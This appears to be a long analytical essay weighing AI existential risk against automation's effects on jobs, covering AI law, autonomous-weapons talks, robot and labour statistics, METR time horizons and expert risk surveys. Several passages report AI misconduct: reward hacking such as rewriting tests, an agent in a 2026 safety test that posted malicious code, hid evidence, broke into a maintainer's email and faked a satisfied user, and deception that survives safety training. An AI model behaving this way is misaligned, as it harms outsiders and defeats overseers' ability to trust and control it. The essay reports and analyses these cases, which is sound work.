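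### Rules for toys, lifts and banks

Law offers a different kind of test, because the people who wrote the older rules were not thinking about superintelligence at all.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The draft borrowed the system used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which manufacturers check a product against set requirements, put a CE mark on it, and watch for accidents once it is on sale. It sorted AI systems by intended use and set no duties specifically for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or a computer virus and have no single intended use. Governments were already discussing how to add such duties when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

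The EU's 2024 law has a separate chapter for such models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves. Product safety thus gave lawmakers a draft to amend, officials who knew how to supervise manufacturers, and a routine for reporting accidents. Companies usually have 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, but ten if somebody has died and two in the gravest public emergencies. EU law had set the same deadlines for medical devices in 2017.

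The American laws borrowed less openly. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They looked at tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are both in SB 53, the law he signed in 2025. SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. New York's financial regulator has given banks the same 72 hours to report serious cyberattacks since 2017, and the state put its new AI office inside that regulator.

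Matching deadlines are suggestive evidence at best, since officials everywhere tend to choose round numbers. The European case is stronger because the text itself contains the product-safety rules. But in both places the older law supplied mainly procedures. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control among the dangers. Concern about that danger came from people who had been thinking about extreme AI, not from experience inspecting lifts, and some of those people had already persuaded the main companies to publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

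It is still unknown whether any of this will help with a superintelligence. A duty to report an accident within 15 days is useful if the next accident resembles the last one and people survive it to use the report.

### Over a decade in Geneva

The international conventions that Carrico wanted on automated weapons have been slow to come. Governments have been discussing such weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014.

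On 21 November 2026 a review conference of the convention's 128 member states ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. A group of experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

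The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes it fairly. The number of governments that want a treaty is a little uncertain. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, while JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

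The convention was more successful in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had brought them into general use. That experience did not carry over to autonomous weapons, probably because many generals think they need autonomous drones, whereas few thought they needed blinding lasers. The diplomats in Geneva now understand the weapons and the law far better than they did in 2014, but this has not removed any country's veto.

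People might still learn something from the failure. Campaigners who could not get a full ban on anti-personnel landmines under the same convention turned to a separate treaty in 1997, which most of the world joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. A landmine treaty can still save many civilians without those countries. It is a poor model for a treaty on superintelligence, because the leading companies are in the United States and China.

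### Warnings about badly chosen goals

In *The Politics of Progressive Technology Development*, Carrico also claimed that thinking about end points would almost never ease the problems along the way or "even tangentially" address them. Because he said "almost", one counterexample does not refute him, but several important ones would make his advice risky.

The best candidate is the warning that a machine will pursue the goal it has rather than the one its makers meant to give it. Leike and colleagues trace this idea back through Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2003 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, and before him to Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Wiener compared such machines to the enchanted objects in folk tales that grant a wish too literally. In a modern version, repeated in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no rubbish, so it breaks its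 own camera.

Researchers now call this reward hacking, and it is a common nuisance. Wang and colleagues describe models that pad their answers because raters like length, invent reasoning to justify a guess, or rewrite the tests meant to check their code. They also write that people long regarded reward hacking as a "theoretical curiosity". People who worried about superintelligence had described the problem decades before today's products existed.

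It is harder to show that the description helped. Christiano and colleagues mention the worry as a motive, which is some evidence that it did. But they also say they followed the same basic approach as earlier work on robots by Akrour and others, and they cite a long line of research on learning from human ratings that began for ordinary reasons. Engineers would probably have run into reward hacking eventually without the warnings. The early warnings seem to have influenced who worked on the problem and when, but much of the method came from people who were trying to make robots act as intended.

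Carrico could also cite Wiener in support of his own view. Wiener was writing about machines of his own time, including a program that had learned to beat its creator at draughts, and he saw where this intermediate stage might lead.

In early 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California brought together people working on unemployment, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* reports a talk about a young researcher who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was also studying it in secret. The blogger also thought the sessions on unemployment and weapons gave respectable scientists an excuse to attend the ones on superintelligence. If so, work on present problems helped with superintelligence in a way Carrico had not proposed.

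Technical researchers at the conference discussed machines that would treat a reward only as a clue to what people want, and would therefore have less reason to resist being switched off. They thought this would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. Slate Star Codex took that need as a perfect example of Bostrom's point that people must study safety ideas early enough to build them into the field. That is a good argument for starting early, but an early idea may still not be adopted. Developers later chose reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was easier to adopt because it fitted the tools they already had.

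### Genes and asteroids

The organisers had chosen Asilomar because of an earlier meeting there. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that most experiments were safe.

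Readers of Slate Star Codex disagreed about whether the meeting had done any good. One wrote that the danger had been "basically null" and that the rules had merely delayed research. Another replied that caution was sensible given how little anyone knew in 1975. The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because we would expect it whether the precautions had worked or there had never been much to fear. The delay was short and the rules were reversible, so if they were a mistake, they did fairly little harm.

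Asilomar is only weak evidence against Carrico, because the biologists looked just one stage ahead. They were worried about experiments they could do within months, and they deliberately left aside biological weapons and the redesign of human beings. Their precautions later proved useful in AI safety, which they could hardly have expected. The 1976 guidelines graded laboratories by the danger of their work, and similar grades survive as today's biosafety levels. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its safety policy on them, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for the same purpose.

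The search for asteroids started with the extreme case. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are big enough to cause a global disaster, and it reached that goal by about 2011. Congress had meanwhile asked it to find 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then. Thinking about extinction still helped with a lesser danger, because later surveys also pick up smaller asteroids, including YR4, which could have wrecked a city.

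However, an asteroid is not the end point of a technology, so Carrico's claim does not strictly apply to it. The search also relied on electronic light detectors, which engineers at Bell Labs had devised in 1969 while looking for a new kind of computer memory. Astronomers began to hunt for asteroids with them in the 1980s. Worry about extinction influenced where people pointed the detectors, but it was not the reason engineers invented them.

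### When lessons carry over

Experience with one problem is more useful for another when the two have similar causes than when they only look similar. Wang and colleagues find the same weakness in training from human ratings, from another model's ratings and from automatic checks, although these methods look quite different. In each case developers reduce what they want to a simple score, and a valid proof may get the same score as a fabricated one. Someone who has caught a chatbot flattering its raters therefore has good reason to suspect a coding agent that passes every test. The main obstacle in Geneva, however, is that some governments want the weapons, and experience with unsafe machinery doesn't help with that.

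The errors also have to be survivable. The Pong program's endless rally harmed nobody. Field reports a more serious case, which Christiano described in Toronto. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as a satisfied user. The incident does not show that human ratings caused the behaviour, since developers train such agents in several ways. People can learn from the incident, but they discovered it after the agent had attacked outsiders, and a more capable agent might have hidden its tracks better. Developers may also be unable to remove a fault they have noticed. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that some deceptive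 behaviour survives later safety training.

Even a good lesson takes time to apply. Nearly five years separated the simulated robots from InstructGPT, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission's first draft. The experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to produce a text. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also thinks those generations may pass very quickly. If they do, the lessons learned from present models could stop being useful before the experts in Geneva have a draft.

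## How large and how urgent each problem is

Carrico and Bostrom had hardly any data about either problem when they argued in the 2000s. Today, statisticians count robots every year, economists study payrolls for signs of AI's effects, and since 2025 researchers have tracked the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own.

### Five million robots

Factories around the world installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, and now have about five million in operation. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, gives these figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. In 2025, China installed 59 percent of the new robots and the United States about 38,500, while installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany.

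Manufacturers worldwide have an average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea's have 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees, yet the country's unemployment rate has stayed close to 3 percent in recent years.

The robots that most resemble Brain's are still rare. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that customers bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, while sales of all professional service robots rose to almost 250,000. Nearly half of those service robots move goods around. Humanoids often need a person to steer them remotely, and factory owners still lack a strong business case for them. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the 7,000 did no productive work and had gone to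 research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were trying out a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant.

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 figure would be a thirteenfold rise in a year, though the bank may be counting consumer robots that the IFR leaves out.

### Three jobs per robot

The best-known estimate of how industrial robots affect employment covers an earlier period, 1990 to 2007. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly each industry adopted robots. A zone with many car plants had high exposure. An American industry might buy robots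 for the same reason it was cutting staff, which would distort the result, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the speed at which the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost for each robot, after allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods in the rest of the United States. The loss was larger in the areas where the robots were installed.

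If every robot installed in the United States in 2025 had the same effect, and none replaced an old robot, the year's installations would eliminate about 127,000 jobs. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month. Robots account for a small share of job losses by this estimate, but those losses could still badly hurt a town that depends on one car plant.

The estimate may not hold elsewhere. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth and colleagues found that German manufacturers also cut jobs as they added robots, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Most existing workers kept their jobs, and manufacturers made the cuts mainly by hiring fewer young people.

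### Young workers since 2022

Economists studying AI's effects on office work have also concentrated on the young, and their 2026 studies disagree. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. A gap of that size would open if employment in the exposed jobs fell by 10 percent while employment among the peers rose by 11 percent, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. The study found no widespread job losses.

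*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

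The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Central banks were raising interest rates when ChatGPT came out, and employers who expect a slowdown tend to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anybody. Comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones removes only some of this effect, because software companies, which are among the most exposed, are also unusually sensitive to interest rates. The evidence so far points to limited harm to some young workers, of uncertain cause, but not to mass unemployment.

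### Brain's forecast after 23 years

Brain's prediction for 2055 is not due for a long time, but he made several others that readers can check now.

| What Brain expected in 2003 and 2004 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Automation removes five million American retail jobs within about 15 years | Retailers employed slightly more people in 2018 than in 2003 |
| From about 2013, unemployment grows and nobody can stop it | Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by the end of 2019 |
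| Computer vision makes significant progress within twenty years | It did, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities |
| A $10,000 humanoid replaces cleaners around 2030 | Unitree announced a small humanoid for $5,900 in 2025, but it cannot do a cleaner's job |

Brain called vision "the key limiter" and thought robots would spread with startling speed once engineers had solved it. Machines did learn to see, as he expected, but robots did not spread as quickly as he predicted. Handling objects turned out to be difficult too, and the IFR still lists doing it reliably among the things humanoids need before they become practical everyday tools.

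Brain's 50 million lost jobs also look a long way off if robots have to take them. At Acemoglu and Restrepo's rate of 3.3 jobs per robot, that would require about 15 million robots, or nearly 400 years of American installations at the 2025 pace. But that pace will change. Brain pointed out how fast the Model T had spread, and if Bank of America is right, humanoids could spread similarly fast from a later start.

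Brain also got the order wrong. He counted jobs in factories, shops, hotels, building and transport, but AI reached programmers and office workers first. Sexton observed in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (2025), a memo for the think tank Third Way, that people associate automation with physical labour, while recent AI had changed intellectual labour most. Developers could train chatbots on the vast amount of text and code already online. Nobody had a comparable record of how hands fold sheets or clean a bathroom, which is why companies are buying humanoids just to collect data. A program can also test code thousands of times at no risk, whereas a robot learning to handle crockery will break some of it.

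Brain expected cleaners to lose their jobs early, but those jobs may now be safer than junior programmers' jobs. Anyone who judges how fast AI is advancing only by the number of robots in the street will badly underestimate it.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by comparing them with people. It first has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

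p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50 percent time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80 percent horizons, which are shorter. If b were 1, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of just under seven hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the machine may finish them in a fraction of that time.

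In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the faster pace, compared with a little over threefold at the slower one. If the faster pace continued, a 27-hour horizon would reach about seven working weeks by November 2027.

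Statisticians have found problems with the measure, but the trend remains despite them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part, because the best models passed thirty minutes some time ago.

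In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also distort the doubling time.

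### Work without an answer key

A program either passes or fails its tests, but much office work has no such check, so METR added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

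The research group Epoch AI gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard staff expect of a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points between reports published about three weeks apart.

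Still, none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Even when they do most of a job, someone else has to find what is missing. This may partly explain why test scores have risen so much faster than unemployment.

### AI that speeds up AI research

People worried about existential risk are especially interested in whether AI can improve AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck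 that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and to avoid helping its competitors it redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Even the researchers who saw everything were very unsure how to interpret it.

Several forecasters have revised their AI timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration in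 AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

These dates rest heavily on one redacted report, and they come from people who had just been badly surprised. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model. That surprise is a good reason to take fast progress more seriously, but not to trust the same model's new date.

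### What experts think the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

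The median rose to 10 percent when the question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. That is a narrower event, so it cannot be more likely than the broader one, and this effect of wording should worry anyone who uses these figures. Different groups answered the two questions, but that does little to make the figures more reliable. Many respondents probably had only a vague sense that the risk was worth mentioning.

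In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, a gap that months of argument hardly narrowed.

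The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked the short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. An AI system did so in July 2025. This error doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction, but it weakens the case for deferring to their lower estimate on the basis of their record.

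Participants in both studies answered in 2022 and 2023, before the systems of 2026 existed. More recent warnings are stronger but less systematic. According to Field, Christiano told his Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano knows the subject as well as anybody, but he is one person, and his quoted warning doesn't include a probability.

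Later that month, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report is hard to dismiss because employees have seen systems that no survey respondent had seen, and most of them have a financial interest in releasing those systems. But Axios does not say how many employees hold this view, and a model that can escape its test environment is still far from being able to end human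 history.

### The sceptics' best case

A sceptic can accept METR's measurements and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. On this view, AI improves fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers train their models on such tasks. Taking over the world would require years of good judgement against people who fight back, with slow, misleading feedback and no way to check the answers, and models are weakest at this kind of work. Even a system that could plan a takeover would need money, machinery and access, which people can withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they distinguish intelligence from power.

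*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives striking evidence for the first half of this argument. Naam is sceptical about how fast AI is progressing, but not about catastrophe as such. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research to estimate that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

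Naam's gap, a factor of 33, is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on METR's tasks, the gap would postpone the danger by only 18 months. More important, he finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay could be many years. But five months is a short time to establish a trend, and the forecasters he criticises have the same problem.

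Extrapolations of technological progress have been wrong before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to predict in 1909 that the pace of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history and technology work, and only secondarily about AI. That may be why the specialists and superforecasters could exchange arguments for months without changing their views.

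Fisher and Severini also distinguish between people who think such a transformation is inevitable and those, like Bostrom, who think it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The sceptics' case works well against the claim of inevitability but much less well against a claim of only a 5 percent chance. To reject even that estimate, one would have to be very confident about the limits of a technology that has repeatedly passed the limits people set for it.

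### Jobs already lost and lives at risk

Applied to eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk comes to 30 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 3 percent comes to 240 million. Job losses from robots so far are far less serious than either, on any plausible count. But the effects of automation are easier to measure. Officials can find displaced workers, ask what they earned, and see within a year whether a policy helped. Economists can soon check estimates of job losses against payroll data. A 3 percent estimate of extinction risk can't be checked in this way, because survival wouldn't prove it wrong and nobody would be left to assess it after an extinction.

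This makes the comparison uneven, and each side can exploit it. People who trust only measured harm will always rank a disaster that has not happened at zero, while people who multiply small probabilities by the whole human race will always rank the harms found in a payroll study near the bottom. It is fairer to compare the recorded harms of the two problems with each other, and to compare their forecast harms separately.

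| | Automation | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| On record | A 19 percent employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs; about 3.3 jobs lost per American industrial robot from 1990 to 2007 | Agents that attacked outside companies during tests; time horizons that double every 3.6 months |
| Forecast | A 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | Median estimates from 0.38 to 3 percent for extinction, and of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, when a permanent loss of power also counts |

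Automation has done more harm so far. Forecasts suggest that existential risk is the larger problem, even at the lowest estimates of its probability, because extinction would be a far greater loss than unemployment. They also show that job losses could become much larger than those in the payroll data. Statistics on young workers reflect only the effects of systems that employers had already adopted, which lag well behind the ones the companies are testing.

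### If there is little time

Short timelines make the case for existential-risk work simpler. Bostrom relied on 10¹⁶ future lives to outweigh present problems, but even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within three years would mean 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, more than the number who die from all causes in a year. Workers worried about losing their jobs would be as much at risk as anyone else. Short timelines also leave too little time for much of the work. A student who begins a doctorate in AI safety in 2027 will finish too late to influence a superhuman AI researcher built that year. This is partly why Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

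Carrico's argument about learning is weakened most, because people can't learn much from stages that last a few months. The practical need to help workers becomes more urgent, but the best kinds of help change. If AI may soon do all office work, cash that arrives next month is a better choice than a two-year course in bookkeeping or programming. A course in plumbing might also keep its value for longer, because robots lag behind software.

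If progress slows, as Naam's figures suggest it might, most of this reverses. Robots and office software would then spread over decades, leaving time to try policies and fix the ones that fail. Work on a slow, permanent loss of human influence would also have more time to produce results, and a student beginning a doctorate in 2027 could still be useful.

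## Whether concern about one draws attention and money from the other

Carrico predicted in 2004 that people who dwelt on Superlative States would neglect the stages before them, and others have since said much the same about AI. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, has made the opposite complaint, that small modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

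The distraction claim is that when concern about extinction rises, work on present harms gets less attention or money than it would have otherwise. The reverse claim is that concern about present harms takes attention or money from work on extinction risk. Both are hard to test, because budgets for both causes can grow in the same year even if one would have grown faster without the other.

Existential risk and near-term automation might compete for public concern, politicians' time, researchers or money. A person can become more worried about both at once, but a committee that spends a day on runaway AI cannot spend that day on warehouse injuries. We can therefore infer little about budgets from evidence about people's worries.

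### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risk makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

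In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and significance. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
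|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
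| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when that many are tested, some will look significant by luck.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. Only one result suggests distraction, a 0.42-point drop in this concern in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its published figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the same effect, so any distraction is likely to be slight.

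Participants in the third experiment thought existential harms were less likely than present ones but rated the impact of both about the same. That is odd if existential harms include the end of humanity, and it suggests that many participants had only a vague idea of what they were rating.

The experiments can't show the effect of seeing such headlines for years, because participants read only five before answering a survey. By 2024, many people in the control group had probably seen similar headlines elsewhere. Participants could also give every danger on the list a nine, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. The regressions that Hoes and Gilardi report cover only the effect of extinction headlines on worry about present harms, not the reverse. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion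 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened.

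### Worries that reinforce each other

Zvi Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising. He argued that giving people a new reason to fear AI does not usually make them less afraid of the other dangers, and often makes them more afraid. For example, a parent who learns that chatbots sometimes deceive their testers may well trust chatbots less with her child.

He allowed some exceptions. People with a fixed pool of money have to choose, and some quick fixes for today's models will not work on stronger ones. Critics who hear five arguments also tend to attack the weakest and ignore the rest. But he thought the serious conflicts were between remedies for different extreme dangers, such as the dispute over whether to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

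Some people who want to halt AI development argue that a halt would help with both problems, since it would slow job losses as well as reduce the risk of extinction. On this view, work on existential risk helps with job losses more than the reverse, because retraining cashiers does nothing to slow AI. The argument is fair when applied to a halt, but much of the money for existential-risk work pays for research, which does not help a cashier who has lost her job.

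### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used a method that keeps people from rating every concern equally. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions and so saw each message a little over three times on average.

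Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Three messages are too few to judge a theme with much confidence. The mental health theme's average was clearly negative, but it would have been zero without one badly received message about an AI therapist who made a patient doubt what was real. A better message about extinction might likewise have scored higher. The method also measures only relative strength, so a message can come last and still persuade some people.

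Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and one of their co-authors works for the campaign agency Blue State. They want to mobilise the public and consider the existential risk real, so they had no obvious wish for messages about extinction to do badly. However, the finding that campaigns need different messages suits organisations that design campaigns.

Trippenbach and colleagues plan to begin with harms that people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. For example, news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful against more dangerous systems. But they concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, or that companies might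 portray the campaign as a moral panic.

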